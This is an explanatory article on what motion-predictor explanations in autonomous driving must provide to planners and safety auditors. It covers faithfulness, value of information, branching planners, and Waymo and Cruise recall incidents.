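# What planners and safety auditors need from explanations of motion predictors in autonomous driving

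## Motion predictors, planners and what an explanation can describe

Motion prediction is the task of forecasting where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because it has to commit to a path before the drivers around it have finished acting. Waymo (2020), which runs robotaxis, listed in a safety report four questions that any driver has to answer: "Where am I?", "What's around me?", "What will happen next?" and "What should I do?" In a self-driving car, the motion predictor handles "What will happen next?" and the planner handles "What should I do?" by choosing a path for the car, which is called the ego vehicle.

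*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from hand-written laws of motion, such as the assumption that a car keeps its present velocity, to the neural networks that now dominate the benchmarks. A constant-velocity forecast is easy to follow, but a neural network computes its forecast from millions of learned parameters, so the reason for it has to be obtained separately. The planner might use that reason to choose a path, and a safety auditor (a person or body) might use it to judge, before deployment or after an incident, whether the system is safe enough.

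### From tracked positions to a chosen path

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and a van on the slip road has to join that lane before the slip road runs out. The ego vehicle's perception software tracks the van and passes the result to the predictor. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of over 100,000 traffic scenes introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), gives a good idea of what the predictor receives. Ten times a second, it gets a box around the van (centre, heading, length, width and height) and a velocity, with a flag for moments when the sensors could not measure it. It also gets the state of the traffic signals and a map made of lines and polygons for lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds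 and the model has to forecast 8 of them, so it has little more than one second of the van's past to go on. The object records do not include the van's indicator lights or the driver's glance over the shoulder.

The predictor outputs several possible futures for the van, each with a probability. In simplified notation, the task Wang and colleagues define is p(ŝ) = f(o), where o is everything observed over the last few seconds, f is the model, ŝ is the future state of the road users, and p marks the output as a probability distribution. A single predicted future would often be wrong because past motion alone may not reveal a driver's intent, which is the reason *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) gives for producing a set. For the van, the predictor might assign 0.7 to merging ahead of the ego vehicle, 0.2 to slowing and merging behind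 it, and 0.1 to continuing to the end of the slip road.

The planner then has to find one path that works for all of these possibilities. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into three layers. Mission planning selects the route, behaviour planning selects the manoeuvre, and motion planning computes a comfortable, physically possible, collision-free path. In the example, the route stays the same, the behaviour layer selects yielding, and the motion layer computes a path that slows the car gently. This leaves room for the van to merge ahead and is still safe if the van hangs back.

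Real systems no longer fully separate predictors from planners. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component, the World Decoder, that predicts other road users' behaviour and also generates trajectories for the ego vehicle. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) labels agent predictions, driving actions and text rationales within one model. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and produce both text and a driving trajectory, also merge the tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that the tasks remain different, because a predictor forecasts what others will do, whereas a learned planner determines what the ego vehicle should do, often as a single trajectory. Much of the newest research on explanations concerns the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, and its results do not automatically hold for forecasts of other road users' behaviour.

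### Intentions, trajectories and the size of an error

An intention is the manoeuvre that a road user is about to make, such as a left lane change. A trajectory is a sequence of timed future positions. In *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction*, Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand (2025) also allow each entry to include velocity, acceleration or forces. One intention fits many trajectories, since the van can cut across sharply or drift over for four seconds.

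Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*, complain that researchers use intention, behaviour and trajectory prediction as interchangeable terms. They reserve "intention" for deliberate action, which comes before the visible behaviour and so gives earlier warning. The datasets they survey are coarser than this definition, since most pedestrian datasets record only crossing or not crossing and most vehicle datasets record lane changes. The warning can still be useful. In one sequence in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026), the prediction for a surrounding vehicle switched from lane keeping to a right lane change about 3.5 seconds before a frame in which the vehicle was already changing lanes.

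Engineers score a forecast trajectory by the distance in metres between the forecast positions and the positions the road user actually reached. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of this distance over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. In the invented example below, each pair of numbers gives metres along the road and metres to the left of the slip road's centre line.

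| Time | Van's recorded position | Forecast A: stays in lane | Error of A | Forecast B: merges | Error of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | (20, 0.5) | (20, 0) | 0.5 m | (20, 0.5) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (40, 2.0) | (40, 0) | 2.0 m | (40, 1.5) | 0.5 m |
| 3 s | (60, 3.5) | (60, 0) | 3.5 m | (60, 3.0) | 0.5 m |

Forecast A has an ADE of (0.5 + 2.0 + 3.5) / 3 = 2.0 metres and an FDE of 3.5 metres. Forecast B has an ADE of (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33 metres and an FDE of 0.5 metres. If both came from the same model, researchers would usually report the errors of the best trajectory in the set, here a minADE of 0.33 metres and a minFDE of 0.5 metres. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also lists the miss rate, which counts the scenarios in which every forecast ends more than 2 metres from the recorded endpoint, as would happen here if the model produced only forecast A.

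Taking the minimum error ignores the probabilities, so a model that gave the merge a probability of 0.02 scores as well as one that gave it 0.9. Ettinger and colleagues proposed another measure, based on average precision, that accounts for confidence. ADE also ignores the direction of errors. A forecast in which the van merges correctly but lags 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 metres behind its real position has the same errors as forecast A, but for a car in the next lane, predicting the merge slightly late is a different problem from not predicting it at all. Wang and colleagues add that a better predictor does not necessarily make the whole system drive better. A model can also reach zero error without anyone knowing why the van moved.

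### Three things an explanation can be about

Suppose that the ego vehicle's dashboard shows a passenger this sentence: "Slowing for the van, which is merging because its lane ends."

A passenger may take the explanation as a statement about the van's driver, who will move over because the lane ends. The evidence for that is outside the ego vehicle, in the road markings, the van's behaviour and what the driver would say if asked. The statement would be wrong if the driver instead wants to get away from a lorry that is following too closely.

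An engineer may take the same words to mean that the model forecast a merge because the map showed the lane ending. Whether that is true does not depend on the driver's motive. The forecast may have come entirely from the van's sideways drift over the last second, in which case the model would have produced it even if the map had shown the lane continuing.

The sentence also includes the claim that the ego vehicle is slowing because of the van. That claim would be false if the planner had begun to slow for a queue 200 metres ahead and would have done so even with the slip road empty. Any one of the sentence's three claims can be false while the other two are true.

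*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people explain self-driving cars by attributing purposes to them. The word "because" can therefore refer to either a driver's motive or a calculation, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) separates two sorts of explanation for the ego vehicle's own action: introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, and rationalizations, which justify the behaviour afterwards. Kuznietsov and colleagues likewise call a decision justifiable if one can explain why it was good without explaining how the system computed it. For example, "slowing for the van" may be an excellent justification even if the queue caused the car to slow.

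Even if a model forecasts merges very well and an explanation correctly describes the model, it doesn't follow that drivers merge for the reasons in the explanation. Sideways drift, for example, predicts merges well but isn't a driver's reason for merging. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that the inference fails for scientific models even when both the model and the explanation are perfect, and the argument fits traffic well. Checking the model's reliability means comparing its predictions with outcomes, such as whether a van merged. Checking the explanation means comparing it with the model. Neither comparison uses the driver's reasons, so improving either one cannot reveal them.

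Oh and Jin still see some use for such explanations. They accept that a description of the model can suggest a hypothesis about the world, provided there is also independent evidence, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. They also grant that a good record of prediction can justify believing a forecast even when no one can explain why it is right.

### Plausible, accurate and faithful

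The terms usually used to judge explanations come from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility without regard to whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a convincing explanation for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the real basis of the prediction.

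Explanations of traffic forecasts make claims about the road, so they also need to be accurate, meaning that their claims about the scene and the road users are true. An explanation can be wrong in more than one place. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) tested explanations of the ego vehicle's own behaviour and planted errors both in the description of what the car was doing and in the reason given. In one condition, participants received the explanation "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" while the car was slowing for a pedestrian.

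A person can check an explanation's accuracy by looking at the road, but can't check its faithfulness by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make good decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Kim and colleagues, whose reference explanations came from people watching driving videos, concede that nobody can supply the vehicle controller's own reasons as ground truth. Researchers therefore rely on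 indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

A forecast can be correct even when the reason given for it is plausible but false. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the van will merge, with the explanation "The van will merge because the lorry in front of it is braking." The van does merge, and the forecast has an ADE of 0.33 metres. But the lorry never braked, and the van moved over because its lane ended. The low error makes the false reason hard to notice. A planner that used this reason might expect the van to stay in its lane as soon as the lorry picked up speed.

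The explanation could instead be "The van will merge because it is indicating." This is plausible and accurate, since the van is indicating and its driver does mean to merge. But if the predictor receives only boxes, velocities and a map, the explanation cannot be faithful, because the indicator is not among its inputs. An auditor who believed it would wrongly conclude that the system can react to an indicator before the van starts to drift.

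The opposite failure can occur when a map is out of date. For example, if road workers have extended the slip road into a permanent lane but the map still shows it ending, the forecast may depend on the outdated map entry. "The van will merge because its lane ends" is then faithful to the predictor but false about the road, and it helps the engineer who has to find the error. An explanation can also be faithful and accurate but unconvincing. "The van's box turned by two degrees and moved 20 centimetres towards the line" may be exactly right, but most passengers would think it a poor reason.

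Outside invented examples, an explanation is seldom simply faithful or unfaithful, because a forecast can depend mostly on drift and a little on the map. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a strictly faithful explanation, and they propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### The forms an explanation takes

Free text is ordinary sentences, such as this explanation of the ego vehicle's action in *X-Blocks* (2026): "The car slows quickly because the silver car was cutting it off". Structured fields are the parts of a fixed form. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset about the ego vehicle, has fields for the scene, the critical components, the driving decision and the reasoning behind it. Attributions are scores for how much each input contributed to a model's output, and Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against treating them as causes. Named concepts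 are quantities that mean something to a person, such as time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would meet at their present speeds. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* traces a surrounding vehicle's predicted lane change to time to collision.

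## What a planner needs from an explanation

A planner uses its inputs to choose a path, so an explanation helps it only by leading to a better choice. If the ego vehicle would have braked for a merging van anyway, even a true and faithful explanation of why the van is merging doesn't change how the vehicle drives. Decision theorists' standard measure of this improvement is called the value of information.

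### Putting a price on an explanation

Let a be an action open to the planner, such as braking or holding speed. Let Y be what the other road user goes on to do, and let C(a, Y) be the cost of action a when Y happens, which can be anything from a little lost time to a crash. Let e be the explanation. E[...] is an average weighted by probability, and minₐ picks the action with the lowest average cost. The value of the explanation, V, is then

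V = minₐ E[C(a, Y)] − Eₑ[ minₐ E[C(a, Y) | e] ]

The first term is the expected cost of the best action without the explanation. The second is the expected cost when the planner takes the best action given e, with Eₑ averaging over the explanations it might receive. The probabilities are already conditioned on the forecast, so V measures only what the explanation adds to the forecast.

In an invented example, the ego vehicle is overtaking a car that is going to move into its lane. Braking has a penalty of 1 whatever the car does. Holding speed has a penalty of 0 if the car moves over after the ego vehicle has passed, and 100 if it cuts in before. The predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that the car will cut in before, so the average penalty for holding speed is 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the planner brakes.

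With an explanation that always gives the correct timing, the planner holds speed without penalty in the 95% of cases where the explanation is "after you pass". In the other 5%, it brakes and incurs a penalty of 1. The average penalty falls from 1 to 0.05, so V = 0.95.

Suppose instead that the explanation wrongly reads "after you pass" in 20% of the dangerous cases. The planner then receives "after you pass" with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, of which 0.01 comes from dangerous cases. Holding speed on that message has an expected cost of 100 × 0.01 / 0.96 = 1.04, which is more than the cost of braking. The best policy is to brake whatever the message, so V is zero even though the explanation is right in 99% of all cases. A planner that trusted the message would do slightly worse than one that ignored it.

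The break-even point is where holding speed on "after you pass" costs 1. If r is the error rate in dangerous cases, then 5r = 0.95 + 0.05r, so r is about 19%. Below that, V = 0.95 − 4.95r, so an error rate of 10% gives V of about 0.46. Errors in the other direction matter much less, since a false "before you pass" in 10% of the safe cases would lower V by only 0.095. The break-even point depends heavily on the invented costs. If a conflict costs 10,000 times as much as braking, the explanation loses all its value at an error rate of about 0.2%.

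Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same kind of calculation to explanations given to people who make decisions with a model's help. They prove that an explanation computed only from the model's inputs and its prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it contains no new information. An explanation can still be useful as a summary if a planner receives the forecast without everything the predictor used, or has no time to process it all, but this isn't guaranteed. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of human decisions made with AI assistance, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

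### A lane change on a German motorway

*LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a scene with enough numbers to try this on. LC-LLM is a language model, fine-tuned on recordings of German motorways, that forecasts one vehicle's lane change and trajectory and states reasons for them. In the scene, the target vehicle is following a truck 21 metres ahead, which is travelling at 87 km/h. In the lane to the target's left, one car is 26 metres ahead at 125 km/h, and another is 13 metres behind at 121 km/h. The forecast positions imply that the target is travelling at about 92 km/h.

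The model predicts that the target will "Change to the left lane for overtaking" and lists four reasons: the vehicle ahead is slower than the target, that vehicle is a truck, the left front is free, and the vehicle to the right front is also slower.

Peng and colleagues did not connect the model to a planner. The last column below applies simple arithmetic to the published speeds and positions, assuming that the car behind on the left is the ego vehicle and holds its speed.

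| Time from now | Target's forecast distance forward | Target's forecast movement to the left | Ego vehicle relative to the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 13 m behind |
| 1 s | 25.2 m | −0.1 m | 4.6 m behind |
| 2 s | 50.8 m | 0.2 m | 3.5 m ahead |
| 3 s | 76.7 m | 1.5 m | 11.2 m ahead |
| 4 s | 103.3 m | 2.7 m | 18.3 m ahead |

The ego vehicle draws level after about 1.6 seconds, and nearly all of the target's sideways movement comes after 2 seconds. If the forecast is right, the ego vehicle gets past and the target pulls in behind it. If the target's driver moves one second sooner, the target has already moved about a metre sideways when the two cars are side by side. The margin is thin even if the forecast is right. With cars 4.5 metres long, the ego vehicle is clear after about 2.2 seconds if the 13 metres is measured from centre to centre, but after 2.7 seconds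 if it is measured from bumper to bumper, by which time the target has moved more than a metre.

So the choice between braking and holding speed depends on about a second of timing, which the reasons don't include. The target is gaining on the truck at only 5 km/h and would need about 15 seconds to reach it. The slow truck is therefore a good reason to change lanes at some point, but that could be before or after the ego vehicle passes. "Left front is free" refers to a car 39 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and pulling away. The reasons omit the car behind on the left, although its speed and distance were in the model's input, because the rule Peng and colleagues used to label the training examples compares speeds only for the vehicles ahead, to the left front and to the right front.

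Each reason is true of the situation on the road, but the reasons would barely change the planner's estimate of the probability of an early cut-in, so they have almost no value to this planner. The forecast positions contain the timing, so the planner would do better to use those instead of the text.

### Six fields

The table shows the published output next to an explanation that could change the planner's decision. The entries in italics are invented.

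| Field | Published output | Version for the ego vehicle's planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which road user | The target vehicle | The same, linked to the object that perception is tracking |
| Which manoeuvre | Left lane change | The same |
| When | In the positions, missing from the reasons | Nearly all sideways movement 2 to 4 seconds from now |
| Under what condition | Slower truck ahead, left front free | *Only once the car behind on the left has passed* |
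| How sure | Missing | *0.005 probability of moving before then* |
| Whether it depends on the ego vehicle's action | Missing | *Yes: the target may move sooner if the ego vehicle slows* |

A predicted arrival time is most useful when the planner can compare it with the ego vehicle's own. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Closing the Loop* to find scenes in which vehicles have to take account of each other. They divide each vehicle's distance to the point where the two paths cross or merge by the vehicle's speed, then take the difference between the two times. A scene counts as interactive if the difference is 3 seconds or less at any moment. For example, if the target is due to reach the point in 3 seconds and the ego vehicle in 2.7, the difference is 0.3 seconds and the scene is interactive.

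An explanation has to state how sure the predictor is as a number, because the planner compares it with a numerical threshold. With the invented costs above, holding speed is right only if the probability of a conflict is below 0.01, and the word "probably" could cover values on both sides of that. A stated probability can still be wrong if the predictor is poorly calibrated.

The planner can monitor the condition attached to a forecast. If the target is expected to move only after the ego vehicle has passed, the forecast no longer holds once the ego vehicle has to slow for some other reason. For the same reason, the explanation needs a separate field for dependence on the ego vehicle. Braking as a precaution would open a gap in front of the ego vehicle here, and the target might move into it.

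Most of the items on this list are just parts of a forecast. The predictor's output can already include the road user, manoeuvre, time and probability, and repeating them adds nothing. An explanation can add most by giving the condition and the dependence on the ego vehicle, since an ordinary set of trajectories with probabilities contains neither. Even then, a better predictor could supply the same information without explaining anything. The predictor used in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) takes a candidate path for the ego vehicle as an input and forecasts how the other vehicles would respond. A planner with such a predictor could compare braking with holding speed directly, so an explanation would be worth having only if it added something to that forecast.

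### How a planner turns trajectories into intentions

Some planners already convert trajectories into a short list of manoeuvres. *MARC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a neural network's forecasts. It finds the lanes each vehicle could follow, matches each forecast trajectory to those lanes, and uses the matches to estimate how likely each lane is. A similar procedure estimates whether the vehicle will keep its speed, accelerate or decelerate. The result is an intention such as "left lane, keeping speed", with a probability.

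MARC also has a list of policies for the ego vehicle, such as keeping its lane, changing lane or slowing to yield. For each policy, it simulates how the other vehicles' intentions might play out, focusing on potentially dangerous combinations. It therefore accounts for how other vehicles' behavior depends on the ego vehicle through simulation, without using stated reasons for that behavior.

MARC then plans a path that starts as a single line and splits into one branch for each future it is preparing for. It delays the split for as long as the ego vehicle's movements in the different futures stay close together, up to a fixed limit. In the motorway scene, the ego vehicle could drive the first second in a way that suits both an early and a late lane change, then brake or carry on depending on what the target does.

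The planner can also give extra weight to bad outcomes. Li and colleagues use conditional value-at-risk, which averages the cost over only the worst share of outcomes. In the invented example, the conflict has a probability of 0.05 and a cost of 100, so the ordinary average for holding speed is 5. Conflicts make up half of the worst 10% of outcomes, so the average over those outcomes is 50. Such a planner needs the predictor's probabilities even for unlikely futures, and an explanation of only the most likely future would omit them.

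Li and colleagues tested the parts of this design in a simulated cut-in where the other vehicle did not cooperate and the ego vehicle had to stay in its lane. They ran each version 100 times from random starting conditions.

| Version of the planner | Runs without a collision | Average hardest braking | Average closest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No branches | 83% | 3.48 m/s² | 1.37 m |
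| Branches at a fixed time | 93% | 2.52 m/s² | 2.53 m |
| Branches at a time that adapts to the scene | 96% | 1.63 m/s² | 3.45 m |
| Adaptive branches with the risk measure | 100% | 1.14 m/s² | 4.12 m |

The version without branches did not react until the most probable forecast was a cut-in. This is decent evidence, from one type of scene, for giving the planner several possible manoeuvres. The experiment did not include reasons for any of the manoeuvres.

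An intention alone leaves out the timing, so MARC also keeps the timed trajectories and combines them into the area that each vehicle could occupy at each moment. If a simulated plan fails its safety check, the planner switches to a fallback such as emergency braking or pulling over.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

If only some facts about other road users matter to the planner, then only some forecast errors matter too. ADE and FDE do not distinguish between them. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, proposed multiplying each road user's forecast error by a weight that reflects how strongly the ego vehicle's plan depends on that forecast:

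planning-informed error = (1/N) Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ

Here N is the number of road users, errorᵢ is an ordinary measure such as ADE for road user i, and wᵢ is its weight. To get the weights, they learn a cost function that reproduces how human drivers trade off progress, lane position, control effort and distance from others. They then calculate how much that cost would change if the forecast position of road user i moved slightly. They chose a cost function over a particular planner so that predictors would not score better just because they suit that planner.

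In one simulated scene, another vehicle is coming head-on. One forecast has it veering into the ego vehicle's path, and another has it steering away. Both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15, but the sensitivity is 0.90 for the forecast that veers in and 0.21 for the one that steers away. The true path has a sensitivity of 0.57, and the version of the weight in this test is 1 plus any excess over that. The error of the forecast that veers in therefore goes up by a third, and the other error stays as it was. (Ivanovic and Pavone call the gap 25%, which is the same gap as a share of the larger number.)

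The same sensitivities could help to decide which road users to include in an explanation. On real driving data, Ivanovic and Pavone found that the nearest road users usually had little influence on the plan, because many were pedestrians on the pavement, so a list of the closest objects would be a poor substitute. But a sensitivity only describes the effect of a small change in position. It can be high even when braking is clearly right and no plausible correction would change that decision, so the value of information is zero.

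In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a bigger problem with testing predictors on recorded data, which they call the dynamics gap. The ego vehicle's recorded path stays the same whatever the predictor forecasts, but on the road a forecast changes what the ego vehicle does, other drivers respond, and the predictor then faces a situation that the recording does not contain. To measure this gap, they ran eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where the traffic reacts, a form of closed-loop testing, and scored the driving on safety, comfort and efficiency.

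ADE on the fixed dataset had no significant correlation with driving performance, but ADE measured during the simulated drives had a strong one. The researchers calculated that the dynamics gap accounted for 77.0% of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70.3% with the more sophisticated one. Counting only the road users who might affect the ego vehicle's plan helped much less, improving the correlation coefficient by 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.77 and 1.16 for the dynamics gap. These results suggest that knowing which road users matter is useful, but less so than knowing how others respond to the ego vehicle.

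Speed also matters, because a planner can't use an explanation that arrives after its decision. When Tran and colleagues made the more sophisticated planner run in real time, at 30 steps a second, it drove better with a constant-velocity forecast, which took a thousandth of a second to compute, than with any of the neural networks. The 13-billion-parameter version of LC-LLM takes 26.72 seconds for a batch of 32 scenes, and the ego vehicle in the motorway scene has 1.6 seconds before it draws level.

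Later, Nakamura and colleagues proposed looking for the forecast errors that led to a worse decision. They use regret, which measures how much worse the planner's action was than the best action in hindsight. Regret is closely related to the value of information. In the invented example, braking is unnecessary in 95% of cases, with a penalty of 1 each time, so its expected regret is 0.95, which is also the value of a perfect statement of timing. Developers could search driving logs for high regret to find moments when better information about another road user might have helped.

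Raw regret is hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated case, the planner wrongly expected a stopped truck to pull away, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved aggressively at an intersection. The regrets were nearly equal, at 11.4 for the crash and 11.7 for the swerve. Nakamura and colleagues replaced the raw scores with the probability that the planner would choose each action if it knew what other road users were going to do. This gave 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve. Retraining a predictor on the high-regret 23% of their driving data worked about as well as retraining it on all the data.

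### Fixed fields or free text

MARC's planning stage works with lanes, speed categories, probabilities and positions, and cannot take a sentence as input. To use free text, a developer would need another program to translate it, and that program would make its own mistakes. In the invented example, a perfect explanation would lose all its value if the translator turned "before you pass" into "after you pass" one time in five.

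Sentences are also easy to leave vague. "It is about to move over" could mean in one second or in three. Software can detect an empty field much more easily than information missing from a sentence. If LC-LLM's explanations had included a time field, the planner could have found it empty and treated the timing as unknown. The sentences about trucks, though true, don't indicate that the timing is missing.

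An explanation in a fixed format can still contain the wrong information. LC-LLM's explanations are close to a fixed format, since simple rules generate the training labels and sort the likely behaviour into eight categories. Under those rules, the lane ahead counts as blocked if the vehicle there is slower than the target vehicle, whether by 5 km/h or by 50. The designers chose this information to explain the target's manoeuvre, but a planner in another car needs different information.

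Free text works better than predefined categories for situations nobody foresaw. A police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a driver who has stopped to let someone out, may not fit any category. The condition field is the most likely to need free text, because no list can cover every possible condition. Even so, the planner can act on a condition only if the ego vehicle's perception software can check whether it holds.

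### Evidence from driving tests

Bouzidi and colleagues ran the closed-loop experiment most relevant to how better information affects a planner. They selected 50 interactive scenes from real driving logs and combined a range of predictors with two planners. One planner uses only the most probable trajectory for each road user, and the other prepares branches for several. They also included an "oracle", which gives the planner the other road users' recorded future trajectories.

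Even with this perfect forecast, the single-trajectory planner caused collisions in six of 50 scenes (12%), compared with one (2%) for the branching planner. These counts are too small to give precise rates. But the single-trajectory planner already had the complete future movements of everyone around it, so an explanation of those movements could hardly have prevented the six collisions. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths without reacting, so the experiment could not measure what a planner would gain from information about how others respond to it.

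More accurate forecasts did not reliably produce better driving either. One predictor with 86% of its parameters removed was slightly less accurate than the full version, but with the branching planner it had collisions in only one scene, compared with four for the full version. The single-trajectory planner did worst with the two predictors whose forecasts changed most from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between this kind of consistency and driving performance, so the effect may depend on the planner. If the effect is real, an explanation whose manoeuvre field keeps switching between "keeps lane" and "changes lane" could do harm even if each version is defensible.

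For planners, tests on recorded data may be more informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight methods on two benchmarks and finds a rank correlation of 0.90 between an overall score on recorded data and performance in closed-loop driving. The collision part of the score alone had a correlation of only 0.45. These figures concern the ego vehicle's path, not forecasts of other road users.

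These experiments varied the forecasts, the planners and the scoring methods. None gave a planner an explanation of a forecast and measured whether the car then drove better, and none compared fixed fields with free text. The case for the six fields therefore relies on the calculations a planner uses to choose an action and on indirect evidence, mainly that planners do better when they prepare for several possible manoeuvres.

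A direct test would keep the predictor, the planner and the scenes the same and use traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. The planner would drive once with the forecasts alone and once with the fields added. A third run with fields taken from other scenes would check that any improvement came from the fields' content, because a planner that became more cautious whenever it received any explanation might also have fewer collisions.

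## What a safety auditor needs from an explanation

A safety auditor can take weeks and replay the same forecast hundreds of times, whereas the car overtaking on the German motorway had 1.6 seconds in which an explanation could help it. An auditor can therefore still use an explanation that is slow or that only an engineer can read. Operators can also gain time to investigate by restricting their cars. After its robotaxis had trouble near construction zones, Waymo (2026) restricted their freeway driving until it could identify the root causes.

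A planner makes a single decision to brake or hold speed, while an auditor decides after a failure whether to leave a fleet on the road, restrict it or demand a repair. The auditor's decision depends on whether the failure will happen again, so an explanation has to help the auditor find that out.

Auditors often start with a large set of events. When the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked the robotaxi company Zoox about unexpected braking, Zoox supplied a list of hard-braking events selected using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. NHTSA found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. In one such event in April 2024, Zoox said, its software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle riding between lanes. The car braked too hard and the motorcycle ran into the back of it. Braking thresholds work well for finding forecasts that overestimated danger, but they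 miss any case where the software predicted no danger and the car never braked.

### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with NHTSA, the tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. A Waymo robotaxi came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision.

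Waymo attributed the collisions to a wrong forecast of the pickup's motion. It wrote that the error could occur when the towed vehicle's rearmost axle was steered so far that the vehicle stayed at an angle and did not follow in the towing vehicle's tracks. (The pickup was facing backwards, so the rearmost axle was presumably its front one, with the wheels turned.) In its blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo called this a "persistent orientation mismatch". Waymo did not publish the predicted path or the reason for it, so the explanations below are invented. They assume that the predictor expected the pickup to move left, out of the robotaxi's lane.

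The explanation "The pickup will leave the lane because it is being towed and will straighten up behind the tow truck" is no evidence that the predictor had treated the two vehicles as connected. Most people would accept it, since trailers do straighten up after a turn. An auditor who accepted it would think that the predictor could forecast how towed vehicles move and had failed only because this truck was badly rigged.

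A true statement could mislead an auditor as badly as a false one. Waymo noted in its filing that the tow truck was using the turn lane improperly. If the auditor took that as the cause of the prediction error, the developer might test the fix only on tow trucks in turn lanes. The predictor could then still fail on a pickup towed at an angle along an ordinary lane.

To find the cause, the auditor has to change something in the recorded scene and rerun the predictor. The following changes would distinguish between the likely causes.

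| Possible cause | Change to the scene | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The predictor expects a towed vehicle to swing back into line | Delete the tow truck | The forecast no longer moves the pickup left |
| The predictor assumes that the pickup is driving itself in the direction it faces | Turn the pickup's box by 180 degrees, keeping its position and velocity | The forecast path changes sharply |
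| The predictor has too short a history to tell a lasting angle from a passing one | Substitute a normal trailer halfway through a turn | The forecast is almost the same as for the pickup |

Suppose that deleting the tow truck changes the forecast and turning the box does not. The auditor could then accept this explanation: "The predictor predicted that the pickup would move left because a tow truck was in front of it. Without the tow truck, it predicts that the pickup will stay in the lane." This is less reassuring than the first version, but another engineer can check it and use it to choose what to test next, such as other trailers that don't straighten up.

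Even this test has a weakness, because without the tow truck the pickup is rolling backwards through traffic by itself. That situation has probably never appeared in the predictor's training data, so the prediction might be strange for some unrelated reason. Smaller changes, such as reducing the pickup's angle by five degrees at a time, would be a useful check.

The cause was probably something about the pickup, because a momentary sensor fault would be unlikely to affect two robotaxis within minutes at the same vehicle. But since both robotaxis met the same unusual vehicle, the two collisions count as roughly one encounter when estimating how often this happens.

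### The hidden half of a bus

Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, gave a fuller account of why one of its driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software continued to predict that the hidden front section would move forward and the rear section would move with it, so the car braked too late.

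The rear section of the bus was visibly slowing, but the forecast relied on an assumption about the front section, which the car's sensors could no longer detect. The explanation "The bus will keep moving with the traffic" would have sounded fine to a passenger. An auditor would also need to know that the front section's position was estimated rather than measured.

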